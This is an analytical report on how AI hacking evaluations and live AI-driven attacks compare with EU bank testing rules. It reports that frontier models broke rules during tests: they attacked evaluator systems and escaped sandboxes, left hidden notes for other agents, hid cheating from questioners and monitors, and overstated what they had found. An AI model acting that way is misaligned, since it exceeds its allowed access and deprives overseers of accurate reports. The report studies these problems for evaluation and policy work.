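Most rule-breaking is less dramatic and affects no one outside the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that a model takes to reach its goal through a shortcut the task should not permit. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. Common examples were searching the internet for a solution, attacking a machine that was not the target, and probing the test software for the answer.

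In one case, AISI accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

An AI monitor read the record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

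| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The true rates may be higher, because the monitor can miss cases. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, and thinks the details of each model's training matter a lot. The rates also don't measure how serious the cheating was, since a run in which a model looks up a solution counts the same as one in which it attacks the evaluator's systems.

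The models' own accounts were little help in finding the cheating. The models did not reliably disclose it when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

### What a rule-breaking run does to the score

AISI reviews the records of runs by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores. Its article doesn't compare scores with and without the cheating runs, but the rates of attempted cheating limit how much those scores could differ. For example, if GPT-5.4 had reached the objective in 285 of its 475 runs (60%), including all 67 runs with attempted cheating, counting those 67 as failures would lower its score to 46% (218 of 475). Excluding them would lower it to 53% (218 of 408). This is the worst case for detected cheating because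 it assumes that every attempt succeeded, and some presumably failed.

Evaluators can count a cheating run as a failure or leave it out, but neither correction is quite right. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model could not have succeeded honestly, when it may have found the shortcut first. Leaving it out assumes that the run was otherwise like the rest. If models cheat mostly when they are stuck, leaving out those runs removes the hardest ones and makes the score too high. It is better to close the shortcut and run the task again, but this takes time and money, and evaluators often have little time before a model's release. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

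An agent that succeeds by breaking the rules can still show a real ability. A model that finds a puzzle's solution online has shown only that it can search, and real companies don't publish instructions for breaking into their own networks. A model that breaks into the evaluator's server has shown that it can hack something, though not the system the test was about. If Mythos 5 had got its code into the open-source project and used it to reach its target, it would have shown an ability that real criminals use. In British regulators' simulated attacks, the attackers often got into financial firms through a compromised supplier.

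A success achieved by breaking the rules would support the claim that a model can reach a target when any method is allowed, but not the claim that it can defeat a particular network's defences, which a range is built to measure. Evaluators should therefore report such successes separately, for example by giving the number of runs that succeeded within the rules, the number that succeeded by breaking them, and the kind of rule broken.

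It isn't always clear whether a run broke the rules. On Zero Energy, AISI counted the Astra models' runs as solved even though the models had used the accidental router error, which was part of the network under attack. Rules that forbid only certain systems or methods are less open to dispute than rules that forbid any "unintended" solution, because a large part of hacking is finding what the builders did not intend.

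### Testing without the open internet

Blocking internet access would have prevented the July 2026 attacks, and it also stops models from looking up solutions. Zero Energy had no internet access. After the attacks, AISI decided that evaluators must justify internet access each time they grant it, rather than allowing it by default.

Blocking internet access makes the test less realistic, since real attackers can go online. It also makes scores harder to compare over time. If one model solves a range in 6 of 10 attempts with internet access and a later model does so in 6 of 10 without it, the later model is probably stronger. Evaluators could measure the effect by running the same model on the same range with and without access, if they could make the connected runs safe enough.

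Evaluators have options between open access and none. AISI is building controls that allow some connections and block others. Evaluators can also put copies of common tools and manuals inside the range, which replaces much of what a model would download but not what it could learn about real people. They could also simulate the people and websites. Astra's 89% shows that such simulations are hard to make convincing, though realism matters less for measuring hacking ability than for finding out whether a model would attack a real person.

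When evaluators remove internet access, they also lose the chance to discover that behaviour by accident. A model that would have attacked an outsider gets the same score on a closed range as one that would have refused. Evaluators who use closed ranges therefore need a separate test of whether models stay within the rules, such as AISI's simulated scenarios.

### How evaluators and governments now contain tests

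Besides committing to tighter internet controls, AISI now monitors tests as they run so that it can flag or block forbidden actions. It has also reassessed its test design on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Those checks should make the scores more meaningful and the tests safer, since an impossible task can't measure ability and seems to push models towards breaking the rules.

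Governments have since issued guidance. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called for sandboxes, human oversight and tight access controls for AI agents. In November the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers hacking tests and tests with reduced safeguards. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, to give it only short-lived credentials, and to practise shutting it down. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and the 3 attacks in 25 samples despite an explicit prohibition support this warning.

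US agencies issued voluntary guidance in October, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. According to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, the agencies recommend technical controls on the test environment, outside auditors and a policy on when to shut a test down. They also advise testers to search their systems for hidden ways agents could leave notes for one another, as one agent did openly in AISI's test.

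The US guidance cautions against relying only on AI systems to watch the agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that companies had come to rely almost entirely on such monitors because there is so much data. Anthropic's search of its transcripts, for example, flagged 9.2 million for a closer look, and spending one minute on each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. But an agent's reasoning can mislead an AI monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's bad reasons made its actions look justified. Blocking a connection doesn't depend on judging the agent's reasons, so it makes sense to first limit what an agent can reach, then use monitors to catch what gets through.

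## Do tests on real organisations avoid these problems?

A test on a real organisation avoids only one of these problems, the artificial target. A real network has people who use it every day, forgotten equipment and weaknesses that nobody planted. This is one reason financial authorities insist on testing live systems. But the organisers still decide where the attackers start, what accounts they get and whether the defenders may stop them. Real attacks have no organisers to make them easier or harder, but nobody keeps a full public record of them.

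### AI agents against professionals on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. Seven sections were open to the internet, and the other five could be reached only through the university's private connection. Every participant got access to that connection and an account with a student's permissions. The study therefore combines attacks from outside with an assumed breach, and its scores do not separate the two.

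The researchers paid each professional $2,000, gave them four days of access and asked them to work for at least ten hours. The researchers' agent, ARTEMIS, ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents, and a separate component tries to reproduce each flaw before reporting it. Nobody was allowed to deceive staff, disrupt services or attack other networks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked.

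Each valid flaw earned points for severity, from 1 for a minor disclosure to 8 for a critical flaw, plus points for complexity:

- if exploited: detection difficulty + exploitation difficulty
- if only confirmed: detection difficulty − 0.2 × exploitation difficulty

The table shows 8 of the 15 entrants that scored.

| Place | Entrant | Valid reports | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
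| 1 | Professional | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 of 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 of 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Professional | 3 of 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

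The scoring rules affect the ranking. The professional in fourth place would have come first on severity alone but ninth on complexity alone. That person reported many flaws in outdated software and, judging by the scores, mostly confirmed them without exploiting them. A flaw rated 2 for detection and 5 for exploitation earns 7 complexity points if exploited but 1 if only confirmed. The better version of ARTEMIS would have come second or third whether ranked by severity, complexity or the number of valid reports, so its high rank does not depend on the scoring weights.

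The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-5 scored almost three times as high in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent, an older scaffold. On a set of capture-the-flag tasks, however, it solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Testing only on those tasks would have suggested that the choice of scaffold hardly mattered. Three other agents found nothing. Two of them refused the task, although the same underlying models did not refuse when used in ARTEMIS.

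The version of ARTEMIS that came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional at $60. The study's summary reports that ranking alongside the $18 hourly cost of some versions, which is easy to misread because the $18 version came seventh. At those rates, ten hours of work cost about $30 per valid flaw for the cheaper version, $66 for the better one and $87 for the average professional. These figures exclude the cost of the people who watched the agents and weeded out false reports.

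### Who benefited from the conditions

The IT staff let suspicious actions through, which helped everyone. This may have helped ARTEMIS most, because ARTEMIS investigated several targets at once, with up to eight agents running in parallel, and that much activity could be conspicuous.

The short test probably hurt the professionals' results. A penetration test usually lasts one to two weeks, and the best professionals tended to investigate further after finding a flaw, which takes time. ARTEMIS tended to report a flaw and move on. The professionals also received a flat fee, so they had no financial reason to keep going. On the other hand, the winner had done a lot of reconnaissance before the official start.

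ARTEMIS could not use graphical interfaces, so it missed a critical flaw that 80% of the professionals found. The same limitation helped it with an old server, whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not open its login page. The professionals gave up on the server, but ARTEMIS got in without a browser.

The researchers' own preparation may have helped the agent too. They analysed how one of the strongest professionals had worked and used that analysis to design a second version of the agent. If the scored runs used that version, its design drew on a professional's earlier attack on the same network.

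Lin and colleagues also checked whether ARTEMIS could find four flaws that people had found but it had missed. It found each of them at some level of hint, but only one when told just which machine to examine. They conclude that it had more trouble recognising flaws than exploiting them.

The result is good evidence that a 2025 agent could compete with professionals at finding flaws in one large, varied network. It is weaker evidence about complete attacks, because participants earned points for each separate flaw and had no final objective. A participant who found ten unrelated flaws could beat one who found a single route to the university's most sensitive data. The test had ten people and one scored run per version of the agent, so the exact rankings could easily change if it were repeated.

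### Bug bounties and commercial AI testers

Bug-bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outsiders to find and report flaws in their systems, offer a much larger set of live targets. A high place in a programme's ranking would be good advertising for companies that sell autonomous AI penetration testers, such as XBOW.

A high place in the ranking shows that organisations accepted many of the system's reports, but not that it is a better hacker than the people below it. Participants choose their own targets and can submit as many reports as they like. Under the severity weights that Lin and colleagues modelled on bug bounties, 50 minor flaws at 2 points each would beat 10 critical ones at 8 points each. Such rules favour software that can examine thousands of websites. The ranking also leaves out the websites where the system found nothing.

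The rules on permitted targets and accepted flaws also shape the result. A programme that covers only public websites rewards skill at hacking websites, and one that accepts only serious flaws removes much of the advantage of submitting many reports. Programmes usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, which rewards speed. They also tend to forbid phishing and to expect participants to stop once they have proved a flaw. Moving through the network and reaching an objective would break these rules, so a successful report normally covers initial access at most.

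False reports matter more in these tests than in an attack. Five of the 11 reports from the cheaper version of ARTEMIS were wrong or duplicates. If a company has a person check an AI system's findings before submitting them, the acceptance rate measures the system and the person together.

Another problem with commercial AI penetration tests is that the vendor can choose which clients' results to publish. To judge the published results, a buyer would need to know which systems were in scope, what logins the client supplied, how many reports the client rejected and how much work people did. AISI published several of these details for the test of its own cloud platform, though the test used a copy of the live system.

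### The espionage campaign of 2025

Real attackers must gain initial access themselves, so their attacks can provide evidence that an assumed-breach test cannot. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

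| Stage | What people did | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Chose the targets, built the framework and posed as employees of security firms | Accepted the false story |
| Reconnaissance | Told it to begin | Mapped the systems of several targets at once |
| Initial access | Reviewed its findings and approved the attack (2–10 minutes) | Found a flaw, developed an attack and got in (1–4 hours) |
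| Lateral movement | Authorised the use of stolen credentials | Collected credentials and tested where they worked |
| Objective | Approved what to take (5–20 minutes) | Extracted the data and sorted it by value (2–6 hours) |

The times come from two examples in Anthropic's report. The company estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, but this measures how the work was divided. A person who spends ten minutes on a decision can still determine whether an attack succeeds. The estimate also doesn't show that Claude needed the approvals. The attackers may have required them to keep control of an operation against governments, where a mistake could have exposed them.

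If "a handful" means three to five, the campaign succeeded against 10–17% of its targets. This is closer to a success rate for attacks that start outside the target's network than any result from AISI's ranges, but it measures Claude and a professional espionage group together. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, which may have stopped attacks that would have succeeded. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so other tools or people may have contributed more than its report suggests.

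Claude also often overstated what it had found. It sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Attacks in 2026

In April 2026, Google had still not widely observed mass attacks run entirely by AI agents (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). By November, Google had reported an attack that its analysts believe was the first run by AI from start to finish.

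The campaign with the most useful numbers became public in October. Satter (2026), in *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, reported for Reuters that a Chinese-speaking hacker had broken into websites belonging to more than 100 companies while doing almost none of the work himself. The hacker used Cairn, a program that coordinates AI agents towards a goal, and left its control panels open to anyone on the internet, where the security firm NorForge found them. Snorre (2026), in *Inside Cairn*, counted more than 1,100 attack projects on 14 panels that probably belonged to the same group.

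EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) reports that the agents tried to breach more than 1,200 websites. With more than 100 companies breached, the success rate was roughly 8%, although this compares companies with websites. Successful projects took just under 23 hours on average. NorForge's researcher estimated that the models cost about $5,000 in total, or about $50 per success and $4 per attempt. This estimate leaves out the operator's time, and nobody can check it because the panels did not record how many tokens the models used.

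The hacker did supply an important input, a list of targets. The instructions that Snorre translated describe confirmed online shops in four countries, with a certain amount of traffic and a working checkout. A person or another program had already done that part of the reconnaissance. The shops were chosen for their commercial value rather than for weak security, so the 8% may be a reasonable guide to medium-sized online shops, but not to banks.

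The footholds counted in this rate are very different from those a range provides. It would therefore be misleading to multiply the 8% of companies that agents got into by the 60% of footholds from which Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones, which gives about 5%. EconoTimes reports that the intrusion at the appliance maker SharkNinja involved a separate product-support site, and that the engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a website run by a vendor. Sites like these may have no connection to the company's internal network. The agents also counted as successful once they had lasting access to a website, and Reuters could not establish whether they had stolen any data. NorForge directly confirmed only one intrusion. Any part of the total that relies on the agents' own reports may be too high, since both Claude in 2025 and ARTEMIS reported successes they had not achieved.

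The case Google reported involved less human direction. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that worked out which flaws new security updates fixed, then attacked systems that had not installed them. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google found no human involvement at any stage of the intrusion, though people had built the system and had to connect it to AI models.

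Others had already claimed the first such attack. In August an Israeli security firm said that hackers with suspected links to China had run an autonomous attack on Taiwan's government (Tom's Hardware, *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*). A month earlier the AI platform Hugging Face had described a breach as autonomous from start to finish, but it came from an OpenAI agent during security testing (Moyo, 2026, *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*). Security firms gain publicity from announcing a "first", and "autonomous" can mean that nobody guided the attack once it had begun or that nobody chose the target. The number of attempts and the help people gave are more informative than either label.

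In some cases, AI sped up an attack after the attacker had already gained access. CyberInsider reports that a criminal used AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. He ran it from the cloud systems of an organisation he had already compromised, so the six hours exclude the time he took to break into those systems.

### What investigators miss

Investigators usually learn about an attack because it succeeded or because somebody noticed it. Suppose AI agents attack 1,000 companies and get into 50, a success rate of 5%. If investigators hear about 60% of the successes and 2% of the failures, they will know of 30 successes and 19 failures, so the success rate will appear to be 61%.

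Google's findings draw on investigations by its incident-response firm Mandiant, its tracking of known attackers, and activity that its own defences detected, according to CyberInsider. Companies mostly hire incident responders after a breach, so Mandiant's investigations include few failed attacks. Some failed attacks become visible outside breach investigations. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Google found that most did not work and that AI had probably written them, according to Otto.

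The open Cairn panels are useful because they recorded failures as well as successes. But they come only from attackers careless enough to leave their panels open. Snorre found no obvious state-sponsored activity on them and assumes that such groups know how to secure a control panel. More careful groups might succeed more often, or less often if they attack harder targets.

Investigators also miss attacks that succeed quietly. Google's analysts think the new tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave obvious traces, which fits the low evasion scores in Irregular's tests. But investigators would find mainly noisy attacks even if quiet AI attacks were common, so known attacks cannot establish that AI agents are easy to detect.

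Results on real organisations also depend on how the targets are chosen. A system that looks for computers without the latest updates selects weak targets, so a high success rate would be poor evidence of how it would do against companies that update promptly. Each attempt costs about $4, so an attacker loses little by abandoning a difficult target. Failures in such a campaign are therefore weak evidence that a company could withstand a more determined attack.

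### What each kind of evidence can settle

Live attacks have shown that AI agents can gain initial access to real organisations, a question that AISI's ranges left open. Agents can break into ordinary websites with few enough resources for one person to attack more than a thousand. Live attacks also show which methods criminals find worth using, which no evaluator can discover by giving a model a fixed objective.

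They are much less useful for measuring how much the AI contributed. Nobody knows how many of the 1,200 websites a skilled person with ordinary tools would have broken into, or whether the same agents would have done as well with a different list. Investigators often cannot tell which model was used, either. Evaluators can answer such questions on a range by running two models from the same foothold or changing a single condition. They can also count every failure and test a model before criminals can use it, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

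Evaluators could bring the two kinds of evidence closer together by copying a real network. Lin and colleagues plan to build copies of live environments so that others can repeat their tests. Evaluators could run the same agent on a copy of the university's network with and without the student account, or with defenders who block suspicious actions. They could also check how realistic the copy is by comparing the flaws agents find there with those found on the live network.

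## How do AI capability reports compare with the financial standards, item by item?

In a bank test, the financial authority checks that the attackers are competent, then uses them to find out how well the bank keeps intruders out, notices them and responds. A test of an AI model's hacking ability instead measures the attacker, and the network is only a target.

Because of this difference, a leg-up in a bank test helps the authority learn more, since it takes the testers to a part of the bank they haven't examined yet. In an AI evaluation, a leg-up limits what the evaluators can claim, since it helps the model whose ability they want to measure. AI evaluators therefore have more reason than banks to keep a list of the help they give, but EU rules explicitly require only banks to keep one.

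### Which bank rules suit AI evaluations

The EU sets minimum qualifications for testers partly because an incompetent tester would make almost any bank look secure. An AI evaluation has the opposite problem if its network is weak, because almost any model would then look dangerous. Evaluators should therefore describe the network as carefully as banks vet their testers.

The European Commission's rules allow a bank that can't find fully qualified testers to hire others if it proves the shortage and reduces the added risks, and the authority assesses the testers against all the criteria. When evaluators have to leave a security control out of a simulated network, they could similarly explain why it is missing, estimate the effect and ask an outsider to check the estimate.

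The rules on recording help, agreeing on objectives in advance and reporting failed attempts need almost no change to fit AI evaluations. Oversight could be lighter than in banking. Even for banks, the Commission wants authorities to approve only the documents and decisions that directly affect the test, to avoid excessive work. An outside body could approve the starting position, the objective and any disabled controls without reading every prompt.

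Banks keep tests secret from their defenders because staff who knew about a test would change the result. In an AI evaluation, the model itself might behave differently if it recognised the test. Evaluators can't hide a test from a model as easily, but they can report how often the model's output stated that it was being tested.

The 12-week minimum doesn't suit AI evaluations. The EU chose it to give testers time to work through every phase of an attack and reach the flags. A model may need only hours, and its token budget and number of attempts affect the result more than the length of the test does. Evaluators can also measure a model's success rate by having it attack fresh copies of the same network many times. Bank testers can't do this because they attack a live system that they can't reset.

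AI developers would also find it hard to adopt the ECB's rule that a test has no pass or fail result, because they need a verdict to decide which safeguards a model requires. When OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might be at the Critical level, it tightened security around saved copies of the model and paused internal work that didn't yet comply with the new safeguards. Such consequences give a developer a stake in the test conditions. A company that wanted to avoid costly safeguards could choose a harder starting position, and one that wanted to impress customers could choose an easier one. Outside approval of the starting conditions would make it more difficult to do either.

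### Four documents compared

GPT-6 Astra is a good model to compare reports on because OpenAI, Irregular and AISI have all reported on its hacking ability. For OpenAI, the table covers the safety overview at the front of the model's system card, the part a busy reader is most likely to see. "Omitted" means only that the information isn't in the text the table covers.

| Item | EU bank test (TIBER-EU and DORA) | OpenAI's safety overview | Irregular's assessment | AISI on Zero Energy |
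|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | Stated: the bank, with the authority's approval | Omitted | Partly stated: Irregular's own test suites | Stated: AISI, which built the range with SpecterOps |
| Starting position | Stated: outside, unless a leg-up grants a foothold | Omitted, apart from "the right tools and access" | Omitted for most challenges | Stated, including the setup error |
| Record of help given | Stated: a compulsory list of leg-ups | Omitted | Partly stated: one disabled protection | Stated as test conditions |
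| Target | Stated: the bank's live systems | Partly stated: "well-protected systems" | Stated by type: current software and hardware | Stated: one simulated company |
| Defenders | Stated: the bank's own, not told of the test | Omitted | Omitted | Stated: none |
| Duration | Stated: at least 12 weeks | Omitted | Omitted | Stated: median time and cost |
| Objectives | Stated: flags agreed in advance | Omitted | Stated in general terms | Stated: one administrator's password data |
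| Independent oversight | Stated: test managers from the authority | Stated only for attempts to defeat the safeguards | Partly stated: an outside company working with OpenAI | Partly stated: a government institute, with a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Publication | Confidential; the authority receives a summary | Public, with a dated log of changes | Public, without technical details of the flaws | Public |
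| Form of verdict | An attestation, with no grade | The model meets the Critical threshold | A "meaningful risk", but no success against fully hardened targets | Results that support the Critical rating |

The gaps in OpenAI's column matter because the summary contains the claim that journalists and officials are most likely to repeat. They aren't evidence that the company hides its test conditions, since a summary always leaves out more than a full report. OpenAI could fill the most important gap by adding a sentence on what the model could access when each main test began.

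Test conditions matter more now that OpenAI has gone from saying it "cannot rule out" the Critical level to stating that Astra has reached it. Saying "cannot rule out" can be sensible even after a limited test, since it expresses uncertainty and justifies precautions. To check the claim that Astra has reached the level, readers need to know what the model had to do and what help it had.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the evaluations that informed its assessment of Critical hacking ability and for "additional informational assessments". Like a bank's scope document, this helps readers see which tests the verdict was based on and focus on the conditions of those tests.

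OpenAI's tests of resistance to jailbreaks show that the company can report conditions in detail. The Astra card discloses the limits of these tests and that half the prompts came from an attacker model whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training. For a further test, it reports results by the number of attempts the attacker gets, and Astra succeeds only if it resists all of them. A model with a 99% chance of resisting each attempt, independently of the others, would resist all of 100 attempts only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Either percentage could mislead if reported without the number of attempts, as could a hacking score reported without the starting position.

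Irregular gives the clearest example of reporting help next to the result it affects. It mentions the disabled browser sandbox in its account of the browser attack, so readers learn at once what the help was and what they can't conclude. The same assessment gives no token budget or number of attempts per challenge. Its total of 86 solved challenges also doesn't show how often Astra discovered a flaw, since some challenges may require finding a new flaw and others only using a known one.

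AISI generally states starting conditions best of the three. Its account of the test on its own cloud platform specifies the attacker's initial access and goals, and its report on the July 2026 incident describes the decision to allow internet access as central to what happened. Readers can judge most of these results without guessing what the model started with.

### Zero Energy as a leg-up log

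The log below presents AISI's published conditions for the Zero Energy test in the form a bank would use. A bank would list only the help that the control team gave to testers who were stuck. This log also lists conditions that made the attack easier from the start, because they limit claims about the model in the same way.

| Help | Reason | Who approved it | What can be claimed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
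| A computer with hacking tools | An attacker would bring tools | AISI | Almost the same result, since attackers can get such tools themselves |
| Direct access to internal services | A router error | Nobody | Nothing about whether the models could have got in |
| The name of the target account | Presumably to make success easy to check | AISI | Probably the same result, since attackers look for administrator accounts anyway |
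| One Windows protection switched off | It worked badly on the simulated machines | AISI | Nothing certain until AISI repeats the test with it on |
| No updates from September 2026 onwards | Presumably because AISI had already built the range | AISI | Probably a similar result if the models relied on flaws they had discovered themselves |
| No security team | AISI tested the attack on its own | AISI | Nothing about networks where somebody responds |
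| Model safeguards disabled | To measure the models' full ability | AISI, using a version from OpenAI | Nothing about the public version |

Only the access to internal services resembles an EU access leg-up, and it would have broken the European rules because the models were not stuck and neither a control team nor an authority had agreed to help them. The ECB's framework would also have ruled out switching off the Windows protection. These rules don't apply to AISI, but the comparison shows how far its test is from one in which the attackers receive help only after trying without it.

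AISI appears as the approver in almost every row because no outside body has that job. According to Constantin, the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the network's design, but that is different from approving each advantage the models receive. A second approver might have asked for the router to be checked before the runs. It might equally have missed the error, since approval works best for deliberate help.

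The log also doesn't record when each grant was made or what the attackers had tried before it, both of which a bank tester's report would include. All seven kinds of help were in place when the runs began, so the models made no attempts to get in without the router error, rather than 12 failed ones.

The log gives enough detail to state the result carefully in one sentence, short enough for an abstract: "GPT-6.2 Astra, with access to the internal network but no login, obtained the research administrator's password data in 12 of 12 runs on a simulated network with one Windows protection off, no security team and the model's safeguards disabled." The abstract of the AI Security Institute's technical report mentions the disabled safeguards and the lack of a planted route, but not the starting position or the setup error, so someone who reads only the abstract will overestimate the models' ability.

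Readers can use the log to find claims that lack support. AISI would have to repeat the runs, changing one condition at a time, to find out which of those claims are false and how much each kind of help mattered.

### What reporting rules require

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models and lists cyber offence among the risks that developers must assess. Developers who sign the code send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The report must describe how they ran and scored their evaluations, what tasks they used and how they drew out the model's abilities.

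The code doesn't explicitly require developers to disclose the starting position, the credentials or whether anyone defended the target. A regulator could reasonably argue that a description of a hacking task is incomplete without these facts, but a developer could write that "the model attacked a simulated company network" and believe it had described the task. The code does require developers to describe the access they give outside evaluators, but this means access to the AI model, not to the network under attack.

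Developers must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These may reveal more, because the instructions at the start of a hacking run often state what login or information the model has. The samples might also show that the model had accidental help. If a model used an unintended opening in a fifth of its runs, five random samples would include at least one such run about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Someone at the AI Office would still have to notice it in what could be a very long record.

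The public gets less information than the AI Office does. Developers who sign the code publish a summary of the report where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive details. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and to state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't specifically require the summaries to include a hacking test's starting access.

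*STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of what a model report should say about an evaluation, including how the developer built and scored it, how it drew out the model's abilities and how people perform on the same test. Most of this would be useful for hacking tests too, but the researchers wrote the checklist for chemical and biological risks, where a typical test is a set of questions and the model doesn't start inside a network.

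None of these rules would need a major revision. The EU code and the checklists could include questions about what the model could reach, log in to and know at the start of the test, what help it received later, and who agreed to each. An evaluator who had given no help could answer in one line.

### Objections to stricter reporting

Detailed reports could help criminals, which is a serious concern, but disclosing the conditions of a test is usually much less dangerous than disclosing the methods the model used. An attacker learns nothing useful from reading that the model started with an ordinary employee's login. Irregular withheld the technical details of Astra's discoveries because some of the flaws may still exist in real products, yet it could still disclose that the browser's sandbox was off.

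If evaluators tell a model which component of a product to examine, publishing that hint could point criminals to an unrepaired flaw. The evaluators could instead publish only the type of help ("a hint about where to look") and give the full entry to the product's maker and a regulator. They should also keep some details of a reusable range secret so that developers can't train models on its solution, but they can still publish the starting position.

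The cost objection applies much more to extra experiments than to the log, since someone who has just built a range already knows most of the log's entries. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, repeating the 12 runs with one condition changed would cost about $2,000 in model fees. Removing six kinds of help one at a time would cost about $12,000, and testing all 64 combinations would cost about $129,000. The evaluators would also have to pay staff to change the range and review the runs, which might cost more than the model. Demanding every combination would be unreasonable, but evaluators can afford to repeat the runs once without the most important kind of help.

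Developers may also object that they release models too quickly for a bank-style process. OpenAI published GPT-6.2 Astra's system card four days after AISI finished testing the model, while a complete EU bank test takes more than a year. This is a good argument against copying the whole process, but evaluators can agree on most of the help before they receive the model. They reuse a range for several models, so an outside body could approve its starting position once and review it again only if the evaluators change it.

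Evaluators can correct the record if they find a mistake later. AISI published its results two weeks after the system card. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health-related scores in the published card because the tests had been misconfigured, and noted the correction in a dated log. A developer could use the same kind of log to add a newly discovered router error.

Banks keep their test results confidential, but the European rules still require testers to write down the leg-ups, even though only a few people will read about them. AI developers could likewise give regulators a complete log and publish a shorter one.

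The case for confidentiality is also weaker for AI evaluations than for banks. A report on a bank describes weaknesses that criminals could exploit in a named institution. A simulated company has no customers or money, so disclosing how a model broke into it puts nobody directly at risk. A bank can also reasonably say that the public doesn't need its detailed results, because its supervisor receives them and can demand fixes. AI developers and evaluators use their results to inform the public, so the public needs enough information to interpret them.

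A common standard could also become outdated, since a rule written for The Last Ones might not cover a model that uses a router error. TIBER-EU deals with a similar problem by combining compulsory requirements with room for national differences. The ECB's knowledge centre checks whether each national version is compatible with the framework, partly because incompatible versions could produce inconsistent results. AI evaluators could agree on what to disclose while remaining free to design new tests. Requiring everyone to use the same range would be worse, because developers could train for it and strong models would soon solve it.

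### How financial authorities have responded to AI attackers

In 2026, EU financial regulators urged firms to quickly improve how they prevent, detect and manage cyber risks from frontier AI, according to Pinsent Masons. Their call covered firms' own defences, not how authorities conduct tests. The EU's test rules and the ECB's framework both date from early 2025, before AI agents had attacked real companies on their own.

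The existing rules allow tests that imitate attackers who use AI. The intelligence provider must identify the groups likely to attack the bank, and if one of them uses AI agents, the testers can imitate it. The Commission also allows the provider to start from a general description of threats to a country's financial sector, which the authority can supply. An authority that added AI-equipped attackers to this description could influence many tests without changing the law. If the provider expects a new kind of AI attack that nobody has yet used on banks, the test can include scenario-X.

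One justification for leg-ups is that criminals have more time than testers, so testers who work faster with AI agents should need fewer leg-ups. If AI made mnemonic's testers four times as fast, they could do 16 to 24 weeks of unaided work in their four to six weeks per scenario, close to the six months that a quick advanced attacker would take. But if criminals used the same AI and sped up as much, the gap would be as large as before.

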